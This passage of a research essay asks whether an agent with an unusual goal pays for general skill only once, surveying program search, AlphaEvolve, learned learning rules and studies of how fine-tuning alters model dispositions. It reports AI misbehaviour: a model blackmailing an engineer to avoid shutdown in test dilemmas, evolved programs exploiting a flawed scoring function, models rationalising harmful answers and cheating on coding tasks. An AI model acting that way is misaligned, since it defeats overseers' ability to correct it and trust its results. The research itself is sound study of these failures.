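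The same paper also proves that the skills give the agent the starting point that minimises its worst-case regret, the most it can lose against an unknown reward. This result assumes that the agent adapts by a particular procedure, which penalises departures from its starting behaviour. Similarly, a fire brigade that cannot predict where the next fire will be does best to wait where the longest possible drive is shortest.

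This guarantee is encouraging for unusual goals because it covers the worst goal as well as the typical one. But it applies to an agent that prepares without knowing anything about its future goals. A designer who expects ordinary goals would choose a starting point closer to those, and an agent with an unusual goal would then have to adapt more. The proof also depends on an assumption about how hard it is to adapt. If some behaviours are much harder to learn than their distance from the starting point suggests, another starting point could be better.

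### Searching through all programs

The most general learner in theory makes no assumptions about states or features at all. In 1973 Leonid Levin described an algorithm for any problem whose answers are easy to check. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives each a share of the time that halves with every additional bit of length, and checks whatever they produce. If the fastest program for the problem is l bits long and takes time t, including the check, Levin's algorithm finishes within

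2^l × t

as Chedid (2017) puts it in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*. The factor 2^l stays the same however large the problem becomes, so in this sense the overhead is constant. It is also enormous. For a program of 100 bits, about a dozen letters of text, it is about 10^30. A task that the program itself completes in a second could take Levin's algorithm 40 billion trillion years.

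In 2002 Marcus Hutter published an algorithm that avoids multiplying the running time by this factor. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes how it searches through mathematical proofs for programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time, and uses the fastest one it has found so far. For any such program p, with a time bound t(x) on an input x, Hutter's algorithm needs at most

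5 × t(x) + d × (the time it takes to calculate t(x)) + c

The comparison is only with programs that have such proofs. It can't be with the fastest program, because Manuel Blum proved that for some problems, every program that solves them has a faster alternative.

For large enough inputs, the first term usually dominates, and the algorithm is only about five times slower than the specialist. This is the closest mathematical result to the claim that a general learner does the extra work for a new goal only once. It applies to chess and losing chess on boards of any size, and to any other goal that can be precisely defined. It is weaker than Christiano's asymptotic equivalence because the factor of five remains however large the input gets.

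The additive terms, c and d, make the algorithm useless in practice. In Chedid's statement of the result, d is 40 × 2^(l(p) + l(t)), where l(p) and l(t) are the lengths of the program and of its time bound. The term c is 40 × 2^(l(f) + 1) times a factor of order l(f)², where l(f) is the length of the proof. Few useful programs have a proof as short as 1,000 bits, which would fit into two lines of text, but even with a proof that short, c would be more than 10^302 steps. The algorithm has to run these steps only once per goal, but no agent could ever finish them, and a chessboard of ordinary size is never large enough for them to stop mattering.

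Prior learning may help an agent by reducing this exponent. In Levin's algorithm, every ten bits the agent can remove from the program it is looking for make the search about a thousand times shorter. An agent that already has an instruction for "look ahead through the possible moves" can write a much shorter program for losing chess than one that has to spell out every operation. If the instructions it already has shorten the program from 100 bits to 30, the factor falls from about 10^30 to about a billion. The agent has not learned to abbreviate the remaining 30 bits from any other goal, and each of them still doubles the search.

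## How well AI systems teach themselves unfamiliar tasks

Levin's algorithm tries programs blindly, so each extra bit of program length doubles its work. A language model that has learned to write code can guess far better which programs are worth trying. Developers have combined such models with automatic scoring, and these systems produce useful heuristics for objectives they were not trained on.

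These systems carry out tasks that people set them, which is not the same as having a final goal. Their success can show how much work it takes to produce heuristics for a new objective, which is the third step of the "paid once" argument. It leaves open whether an agent that wanted the objective for its own sake would have acquired the same general skill, or would keep wanting the objective.

### Evolving a heuristic for any score

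AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, improves computer programs by trial and selection. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, a person defines what counts as success and the system works out how to achieve it. The person supplies a starting program, however crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that runs any candidate program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

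1. Draw a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, and a few others as inspiration.
2. Put them into a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided.
3. Have a language model propose changes to the parent's code.
4. Apply the changes and score the new program.
5. Store the program and its score, so that good programs can become parents later.

The scoring function is close to being a goal slot, because a user can replace it without changing the language model, the database or the loop. But it lies outside the language model, whose parameters stay the same regardless of the score.

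Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In their usual set-up, each program in the database is a search heuristic. It has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, and its score is that of the best solution it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates using little compute. Heuristics that search broadly may do best early in a run, and ones that make fine adjustments may do better later. AlphaEvolve finds its heuristics by testing them, unlike problem relaxation, which requires an agent to see which constraints it can drop.

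Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement of the system, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a follow-up a year later, report gains on very different objectives:

| Year | Objective | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Scheduling work in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of computing resources on average |
| 2025 | Speeding up a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, Google's language model | 23% faster, which cut training time by 1% |
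| 2025 | Speeding up FlashAttention, a routine in many language models | Up to 32.5% faster |
| 2026 | Finding workable power flows for an electricity grid | Success rose from 14% to over 88% |
| 2026 | Detecting variants in DNA | 30% fewer errors |
| 2026 | Planning delivery routes | 10.4% more efficient |

AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years. It matched the best known result on about 75% of more than 50 open mathematical problems and beat it on about 20%.

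Within weeks, a team using the optimisation software FICO Xpress had beaten several of these records, including results on packing circles, according to Zuse Institute Berlin. Xpress is also a general tool, and the team had to formulate each problem for it. Other developers have since built systems similar to AlphaEvolve but cheaper. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source one that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. The system in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) is a single script that keeps no database of programs, and it broke ten circle-packing records for $28.

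Most of the work in such a run does not contribute to the best program. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, analysed 121 runs of four systems, each with 100 rounds of changes. On the mathematical tasks, typically only about six successive changes connected the starting program to the best one. About 30% of the lines the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. The researchers also took programs from the middle of runs and tuned their numerical settings with a standard method, using only 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program did at least as well as the best program from the whole run. The amount of work in a current run is therefore a poor guide to how much the objective requires, and better search could reduce it considerably.

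### What people still have to supply

Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem in a few hours or less. Beating the best published result on one fairly easy problem took only a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap language model. These goal-specific costs are small, but they exclude the human knowledge that went into the prompts.

Georgiev and colleagues found that experts in a problem always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users did. Even a small hint could make a large difference. One task was to find a small Nikodym set, which is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In a grid of q² points, where q is itself a square, the best sets AlphaEvolve found without hints left out a number of points proportional to q log q. When the researchers told it that a set could leave out about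 q^(3/2) points, it soon found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually matched it. If q is 10,201, q^(3/2) is about a million and q log q is about 94,000.

An agent with an unusual goal may have nobody to give it such hints, so it may not know what is achievable until it has tried. Georgiev and colleagues also got better results when they gave AlphaEvolve a family of related problems in one run, because a heuristic for one problem was a good starting point for the others. This approach would help less with a goal that has no closely related problems.

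Stating the objective can take longer than solving the problem. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve worked for many months to find the hidden constraints and the scores that would guide it to valid solutions. An agent that wants paperclips may be able to skip most of this work because paperclips are easy to count, but an agent that wants a flourishing future could spend most of its effort writing the scoring function.

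A flawed score also becomes more dangerous as the search improves. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each on five tasks. In one task, the program had to schedule 100 database transactions to finish as early as possible, but the scoring function didn't check that all 100 were included. In two of the 40 runs of one method, the program scheduled only one transaction. That schedule finished at time 46, while the best schedule from the only method that never left any out finished at 227.

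A randomly chosen run from those 40 has a 5% chance of containing this exploit. The chance that at least one run contains it rises to 44% with ten runs and 76% with twenty. A scoring function that is good enough for a weak search may therefore fail with a stronger one. If people have to check and repair the scoring function every time the search improves, the goal-specific effort keeps growing with capability, for much the same reason that Armstrong's monitor would have to improve along with its worker. This applies to ordinary goals too, so an unusual goal is at a disadvantage only if it is harder to score.

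The search methods themselves need adjusting. When Oved and colleagues tested methods on a scheduling task with a tenth of the full budget, one did best with 4 long runs and another with 36 short ones. The best way to divide the budget also varied by task, and they know of no way to predict it without first trying many combinations.

### Whether better models need less search

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of samples from small language models to evolve 10 to 20 lines of code. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples from stronger models to evolve hundreds of lines. If the number of samples fell a thousandfold and each became 30 times as expensive, their total price would fall by a factor of about 33, even though the models took far more resources to train. The price ratio would therefore fall steeply.

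AlphaEvolve also has richer prompts and better feedback than FunSearch, so its stronger models explain only part of the improvement. Testing candidates can also take more resources than generating them. FunSearch needed tests that took at most 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve can devote around 100 hours of computing to a single candidate. At those limits, a million FunSearch tests would take about 330,000 hours and a thousand AlphaEvolve tests would take 100,000, a much smaller reduction than the thousandfold drop in the number of tests. A stronger model can reduce the number of tests, but it can't shorten the wait to find out whether a plan worked in the real world.

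Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap model with a stronger one. On an easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but the stronger one cost about 15 times as much per unit of text read and 30 times as much per unit written. The stronger model therefore cost roughly 7 to 15 times as much overall. On the harder problem of Nikodym sets, the cheap model failed to find the most elaborate constructions. An agent can use a cheap model for the easy parts of its goal, so its goal-specific cost doesn't have to rise in proportion to the size of its best model.

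### A learning rule found by machine

AlphaEvolve writes heuristics for one objective at a time. Researchers can also improve the learning method, so that every later objective takes less work. A reinforcement learner follows a rule for changing its behaviour after each experience. Until recently, people designed nearly all such rules by hand, but *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes one that a machine discovered.

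They used a neural network, the meta-network, as the rule. Its parameters started out random, so the rule was useless at first. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, used the same meta-network to update themselves. The researchers then estimated which changes to the meta-network would have made the agents perform better, applied them, and repeated the process.

The first version, Disco57, came from training on 57 Atari video games. Without further adjustment, it trained new agents on two collections of tasks it had never encountered: ProcGen, whose games generate new levels automatically, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. A second version, Disco103, learned from both collections as well as the Atari games. The researchers tested both versions on three more unfamiliar games, Crafter (survival), NetHack (dungeon exploration) and Sokoban (pushing boxes into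 place). Across the benchmarks, the discovered rules beat or were competitive with the best existing methods. They also worked for agents much larger than those used to discover them, and the rule improved as the researchers increased the number and variety of environments.

Such a rule is an especially pure example of convergent skill because it contains no plan for any particular game, and an agent's goal affects learning only through the rewards the agent receives. Even so, every new agent has to train on its own game. Suppose that discovering a rule takes a one-time 1,000 units of computation and reduces each later training run from 10 units to 8. After 500 runs, the savings equal the computation used for the discovery, but training for each new goal still takes 8 units.

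The test environments also differ more in their worlds than in how unusual their goals are. They are games and puzzles in which agents are trained to pursue scores that people designed. The results give little evidence of how well an agent would learn to pursue a goal that rewards what games normally punish.

In most reinforcement learning, people still do some of the specialising by hand. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* notes that finding suitable settings when moving an algorithm from video games to robotics, for example, takes considerable effort, expertise and computation, and it presents Dreamer, an algorithm meant to master new domains without such adjustments. Evolutionary coding systems can also help design learning methods. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms With Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and Hennes (2026) used one such system, AlphaEvolve,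 to search for ways of training agents in games with several players and hidden information.

### Games with an unstated aim

AlphaEvolve gets an explicit score and the Disco agents get rewards throughout training. In ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, an agent instead enters an unfamiliar turn-based game with no instructions and has to discover what its actions do and what counts as winning (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In a hypothetical game with a grid of coloured squares and four unlabelled buttons, the player might find that one button moves a blue square, that touching red sends it back to the start, and that the level ends when the blue square fills an outline.

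Each game has a series of levels, so a player can use what it learned on one level in the next. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) adds that feedback is sparse, so an agent may have to take many actions before it finds out whether they helped. The designers wanted to measure efficiency as well as success. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a plan to compare how efficiently people and AI systems use their actions, to measure how efficiently they learn.

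When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*; *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Astra reached 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models.

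This is strong evidence that general models can now teach themselves small, unfamiliar tasks while doing them. It weakens the suspicion that they succeed only where training has already given them the right shortcuts. But part of the progress could have come from training on similar games after the test appeared. The adapted set-up also changed the same model's score by almost 30 points, so performance still depends heavily on how people connect a model to a task.

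ARC-AGI-3 is too hard as a model of an unusual goal in that the player must infer each game's aim, whereas an agent that wants paperclips already knows its goal. But it is also too easy, because the designers chose games that are easy for people, so the aims must be ones that people find natural to guess. The player also drops each aim when the game ends. It has to work out what somebody else counts as success, and an agent can do that well without acquiring a new final goal.

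### Uncommon versions of familiar tasks

A high score on unfamiliar games doesn't show how much the unfamiliarity lowered it. Measuring this effect requires two tasks that use the same procedure, one common and one rare. McCoy and colleagues made such comparisons in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), including on the task of decoding simple ciphers. The rot-13 cipher, which people often use online, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "hello" becomes "uryyb". Moving each letter two places, which gives "jgnnq", is no more complicated but much rarer.

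The language models of the time did better on common versions of tasks and when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. McCoy and colleagues traced this to the models' training to predict the next word. Success depended partly on how often a task or an answer appeared in the training text, as well as on how difficult the task was. They also thought it remarkable that systems trained to predict words could decode rot-13 at all.

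Alam's 2026 experiment with finished board games is a more recent comparison, since it asked models to apply either the normal rule for winning or its reverse. Its figures show that even the question of whether the gap has narrowed depends on how one measures it:

| | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, normal rule | 67.1% | 85.0% |
| Accuracy, reversed rule | 52.5% | 74.1% |
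| Gap in percentage points | 14.6 | 10.9 |
| Errors under the reversed rule for each error under the normal rule | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Reasoning narrowed the gap by a quarter in percentage points. But it removed more than half of the errors under the normal rule and less than half under the reversed one, so the error rate under the reversed rule became a larger multiple of the rate under the normal rule. These figures compare the same models with and without reasoning, so they don't show how the gap changes from one generation of models to the next. Measuring that would require giving each generation the same pairs of tasks.

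The useful measure here is how much extra work a model needs to do as well on the rare version of a task as on the common one. Models that reasoned about the reversed rule did better than models that answered directly under the normal rule, so on this task, enough extra reasoning more than made up for the unfamiliar goal. But unless the agent stores what it worked out, it has to repeat that reasoning each time, just as it would if it planned every decision from scratch.

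### How small the specialising changes are

A language model can store a new skill by changing its parameters. Two studies from 2025 found that reinforcement learning changes relatively few of them. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, examined 10 models and 7 training algorithms and found that training changed only 5% to 30% of the parameters. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports almost the same range. It also reports that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, changed about 85% to 95% of the parameters.

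A low-rank adapter is designed to make only a small change to a model. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables of numbers to each large table of parameters. For example, a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns holds 16 million numbers. A rank-32 adapter for it uses one table of 4,000 by 32 and another of 32 by 4,000. Together they hold 256,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many as the original.

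A change that alters few parameters can still have high rank. For example, adding 1 to each number on the diagonal of the large table would alter only 4,000 of its 16 million entries, but no adapter of rank below 4,000 could reproduce that change exactly. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made similar changes, which altered few parameters but had nearly full rank. So a small number of altered parameters doesn't mean that the new behaviour is simple.

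It also doesn't mean that finding the change took little computation. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives the computing time for each stage in developing a model for Indian languages. The stages add up to about 53,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), excluding discarded runs and experiments. Further training on text took about 35,000 hours, supervised fine-tuning 17,000 and reinforcement learning 763. The share spent on the specific goal depends heavily on which stages one counts. Reinforcement learning was just 1.4% of the total, but supervised fine-tuning was about a third. Since the developers began with further training on text, one could even count all 53,000 hours as time spent specialising an earlier model.

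AlphaEvolve's language model never learns from its attempts, so in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) let a model train on a single problem while trying to solve it. Their method, TTT-Discover, runs for 50 steps. At each step it generates 512 attempts, scores them, and updates a rank-32 adapter, favouring the very best attempts over good average performance. It also starts new attempts from promising earlier solutions. A run costs about $500.

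The method beat the best earlier results on almost every problem it was tested on. For one calculation on a graphics processor, the best human-written program took 4,531 microseconds and the method's program took 2,198. On another type of processor, the time fell from 1,371 to 1,161 microseconds. The method also improved a bound on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, from 0.380924 to 0.380876.

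The underlying model was gpt-oss-120b, whose training run took 2.1 million processor-hours on Nvidia H100s, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, and the $500 for one problem is about 0.012% of it. The share would be 0.024% at $1 an hour and 0.006% at $4. The true general cost was higher, because OpenAI must also have paid for experiments and data.

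That is the cost of solving one problem, but a final goal may involve a great many. TTT-Discover looks for a single excellent solution, not a policy that works in other situations. Finding 8,400 such solutions would cost an agent as much as the original training run. An agent with an ordinary goal would also have problems to solve, so the extra cost of an unusual goal depends on how many of its problems nobody else has solved. The figure also comes from one model at one level of capability, so it can't be used to tell whether the ratio falls as models grow.

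### Drawing out skills or adding them

Specialising may take so little because the model already has the skill. On this view, further training merely makes a model more likely to use methods it learned from its original data, and learning something the data never contained would take much more. The small changes that Mukherjee and colleagues measured fit this view. They also found that training runs with different data or algorithms changed many more of the same parameters than chance would predict. This could mean that training adjusts mechanisms the model already has, though learning a new skill could also involve shared mechanisms.

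One way to test whether a model already had a skill before training is to give the untrained model many attempts and see whether it ever succeeds. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared their method with the original model making the same number of attempts, 25,600. Failure in such a test doesn't prove that the skill was missing, because the model may succeed too rarely for it to show up. A model that finds a solution once in 10,000 attempts on average has a 92% chance of finding it at least once in 25,600, but a model that finds it once in a million has only a 2.5% chance.

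Both the typical attempt and the best attempt improved during the training runs. Repeating the same prompt to an unchanging model could not have improved the typical attempt. But learning was not the only cause, because the method reuses earlier solutions, which gave later attempts better starting points.

Georgiev and colleagues thought AlphaEvolve was best at finding the right combination of standard ideas, and probably the wrong tool for problems that needed deep new insights. They were describing the 2025 system, and AI has since gone much further in mathematics. But their description fits the idea that general training supplies the ideas and the search for a particular solution combines them.

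If so, this supports the "paid once" argument wherever the ingredients suit the goal. The agent already has them from its general training and only has to find the right combination. The objection matters more for a goal that needs ingredients no one has had a reason to write about. Faster programs, denser packings and better delivery routes are new tasks of a kind that people have pursued for decades. Learning these with little effort doesn't guarantee that an agent can do the same for goals unlike anything in its training data.

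For an agent with limited computing power, there is no sharp boundary between drawing out a skill it already has and adding a new one. A method the agent would find once in a million attempts is hardly more useful than one it lacks, until training or search makes it reliable. That training or search is part of the goal-specific cost whether it draws out a skill or adds one. Training that makes a model better at a task can also change its dispositions, including what it tends to aim at.

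## Whether a goal survives further learning

An agent with an unusual goal needs a lot of training before it can pursue anything well, and that training may change its goal. Someone or something else has to educate an agent that wants paperclips until it can see that studying metallurgy would lead to more of them. If its teachers reward it for learning metallurgy, it may end up wanting to do metallurgy.

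### Three orders of learning

One solution is to teach general skills first and add the goal later. Developers of language models mostly do this, training a network on an enormous amount of text and then shaping how it behaves. Agents with different goals can share the same general training, so each needs separate training only for its own goal. The danger is that the network will already have acquired dispositions from the text, and that adding the goal will change them only superficially.

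An agent can start with its goal and learn its skills afterwards. Every later lesson could then change the goal, so the agent or its designer may have to keep reinforcing it. A designer can also teach the goal and skills together by mixing material about the goal into everything the agent learns. This might embed the goal more deeply, but an agent with another goal could not reuse the result.

Invented figures show how much the order could matter. Suppose that ten agents have ten different goals, that installing a goal takes 10 units, and that an agent which starts with its goal needs an extra 5% of its general training to reinforce it:

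| Order of learning | Cost per agent if general training takes 1,000 | Cost per agent if general training takes 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Skills first, shared by all ten agents | 110 | 1,010 |
| Goal first, with reinforcement | 1,060 | 10,510 |
| Both together | 1,010 | 10,010 |

Agents with the same goal can share their training, whatever order it happens in. So if a goal has to be present from the start, an agent with a popular goal can share its general training with a thousand others, while an agent with a unique goal needs a full run of its own. The extra training per agent for an unusual goal would then be nearly as much as the whole of general training, and would grow with it.

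Most experiments on these questions measure something less than a final goal. Some measure a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as giving reckless advice, in certain circumstances. Others measure how well a model sticks to a task it has only because of its instructions. An agent with a final goal would keep making new plans for it in unfamiliar situations, without instructions, and would sacrifice other things for it.

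### Small changes with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an insecure answer. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, using 6,000 examples in each (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After GPT-4o was trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, a user asked it for quick ways to make money, and it suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

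Reinforcement learning had the same effect on another model, although it supplies only a score for each answer and no example to copy. Wang and colleagues took this as a hint that the broad disposition was already in the model and easy to find. They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. They picked the ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled the misalignment, including one that corresponds to a toxic character. Strengthening that feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

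Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public parameters. Strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They traced the features to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency.

Very little training is enough to do this. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), each run took 20 to 75 minutes on one graphics processor, with a rank-32 adapter. Other researchers have done it with a rank-1 adapter, which adds only 8,000 numbers for a 4,000 by 4,000 table, or 0.05% of the table's size. The resulting change can be large. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised one model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%.

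But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the effect appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more prone to it (a correlation of 0.67). The models learned the narrow task before their behaviour changed elsewhere, so stopping training early usually avoided the wider change and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. The training method also matters. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model became broadly misaligned when a rank-32 adapter was trained on insecure code, but not when all its parameters were trained on the same data.

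If a fixed amount of training shifts a larger model just as easily, then the share of training needed to change a disposition falls as models grow, as the "paid once" view predicts. A correlation across 12 models is weak evidence for that. The same ease also makes the new disposition easy to undo. Wang and colleagues fully restored a model with about 200 harmless examples after 6,000 examples of insecure code had misaligned it. Fewer than 6,000 might have been enough to misalign it, but the comparison suggests that restoring a model's usual character is easier than changing it.

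A misaligned model of this kind doesn't seem to have a new final goal. It recommends bank robbery when someone asks about money, but it isn't planning a robbery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, each trained on 13 datasets, for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, which would be odd if they had all acquired the same aim, such as harming people.

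Villains are also common in fiction, so this training probably only had to bring out a character the model had already learned. The model may not have learned any such character for an unusual goal.

An arbitrary preference is a better test. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained one into gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. They wrote several versions of a constitution with the same five rules, one of which was to prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones. They trained the model first on documents describing the rules, then on example answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. Afterwards it almost always chose one of the six preferred cheeses, which it had rarely done before. Its scores on tests of science and of following instructions fell after the first stage but nearly recovered by the end.

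So a capable model can acquire a pointless preference without a lasting loss of ability. Domingues and colleagues warn that many studies of misalignment can't show this, because they don't separate changes in disposition from lost competence. A model that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine may be malicious, or may have forgotten the right one. The cheese test avoids that confusion, but the model only has to choose between two cheeses, which is far from pursuing cheese as its main goal.

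### How far a trained disposition reaches

A final goal has to guide an agent in situations that its training never covered. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how far training carries over to new situations in Claude, Anthropic's language model. They tested it with fictional dilemmas in which it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced similar dilemmas and behaved well. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

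The rate fell to about 3% when the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, and to about 1% when the researchers increased the training material to 85 million tokens (pieces of words). They then achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens of a different kind of material, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on near-copies of the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in such audits.

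The amount of goal-specific training would rise with every new thing an agent learned to do if each new kind of situation required its own 30 million tokens, but not if 3 million tokens of explanation covered them all. Anthropic has seen some of both. Nearly all of its earlier training against harmful behaviour consisted of conversations, which was enough for models that mainly conversed, but models that used tools needed further training. Part of the remedy was modest, however. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to the existing conversations, misbehaviour in the dilemmas fell faster, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations.

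Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had seen signs of this. In one test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, and after training it gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. The training had attached some of the values to a character called Claude, which the model did not always play.

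Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report better results for narrower aims. AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests not used in the search and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they largely preserved general capability. However, these faults already had public tests to optimise against, and an agent with an unusual goal may have none.

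Training on 6,000 pieces of bad advice can change a model's whole character, yet 10,000 examples of good conduct barely change how it handles one kind of dilemma. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when later training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned to predict from its original training text. On that account, the number of examples matters less than whether they evoke a character the model has already learned. Earlier training can also determine which character they evoke. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models went through identical fine-tuning but ended up with different values because they had first been trained on documents about different sets of principles.

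For an unusual goal, this suggests adding documents that depict the missing character to the early training text. Doing so loses some of the benefit of shared training, but the documents can be a small addition to a general model's training and need not appear throughout it.

### Dispositions under later training

Developers can add such documents as early as the original training text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text that included extra documents about AI systems. When the added documents described well-behaved systems, the models' misalignment score fell from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

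OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much less success with the same documents on a larger model. After a model the size of o4-mini had finished its general training on text, the researchers made three versions of it. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well, another on the same number about systems behaving badly, and the third on neither set. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning. The versions still differed in the expected order on questions close to the documents. But on realistic tests in which they acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly, and on one test of concern for human well-being, the version trained on documents about bad behaviour did better than the one trained on documents about good behaviour.

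The three versions also did equally well on tests of science and programming. But the dispositions had mostly faded by then, so the result is not good evidence that dispositions have no effect on capability.

Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effects of documents about Claude's constitution lasted. In one experiment, the documents and fictional stories together cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In another, the gains from such documents persisted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's reasoning training rewarded the model more or less regardless of how it treated people. Most of what an agent with an unusual goal learns will probably neither favor nor oppose that goal, like the mathematics and coding, so the OpenAI result is more worrying for such an agent.

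Some later training will conflict directly with the goal. After giving gpt-oss-20b its constitution, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded it for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems. When the original model was trained the same way without the constitution, its rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. Models with the constitution reached 60% after 60 steps and about the same rate as the original after 120. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on other prompts kept the rate to 65%. The rate rose about as slowly in a model whose constitution had no rule against harm, so the rule itself did not cause the slowdown.

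Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models argued in their reasoning that their rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers. If a goal can fail in this way, asking an agent what it wants is a poor test of whether the goal has survived, because the agent may state the goal in the same words but interpret them differently. After a different course of training that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, models with the constitution still cheated less than the original model on unrelated written tasks, though the preference for America that the constitution had taught them often weakened.

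These results don't refute the argument that an agent with a reflectively stable goal would protect it, because the models could not choose their training. They may have influenced it, since reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that occurs at least occasionally. If a model had never answered a harmful request, there would have been no such answers to reward. But the constitution had not made the models refuse that consistently.

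Rehearsing old examples can protect an early disposition. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), small networks learned from people to respect a constraint, then trained in a setting that rewarded only finishing the task. One network kept rehearsing all its old examples. In situations where people had never broken the constraint, its violation rate rose from under 0.1% to about 12% after roughly 21 encounters with each situation. Networks that didn't rehearse broke the constraint more than 99% of the time within five encounters. If old examples have to make up a fixed share of everything an agent studies, the amount of rehearsal needed to keep its goal grows in proportion to its learning, like the 5% for reinforcement in the table above.

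An agent that teaches itself may be less likely to lose its goal than one that others teach. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tracked seven instilled traits, including superstitious optimism and pessimism about Nvidia's shares, in models trained repeatedly on their own outputs. Later rounds of training mostly added little to the effect of the first.

An agent may also revise its values to perform better. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) gave coding agents written values such as openness or conservation and let some of them edit these values as they worked. With editing, the gap between the best and worst average scores was a third as large as with fixed values. Agents that started with conservation improved and agents that started with openness got worse, so editing did not reliably help. These values were guidance for doing a job well, and an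 agent has no reason to protect such guidance if it turns out to be unhelpful, whereas it would have a reason to protect a final goal.

### Assigned tasks under pressure

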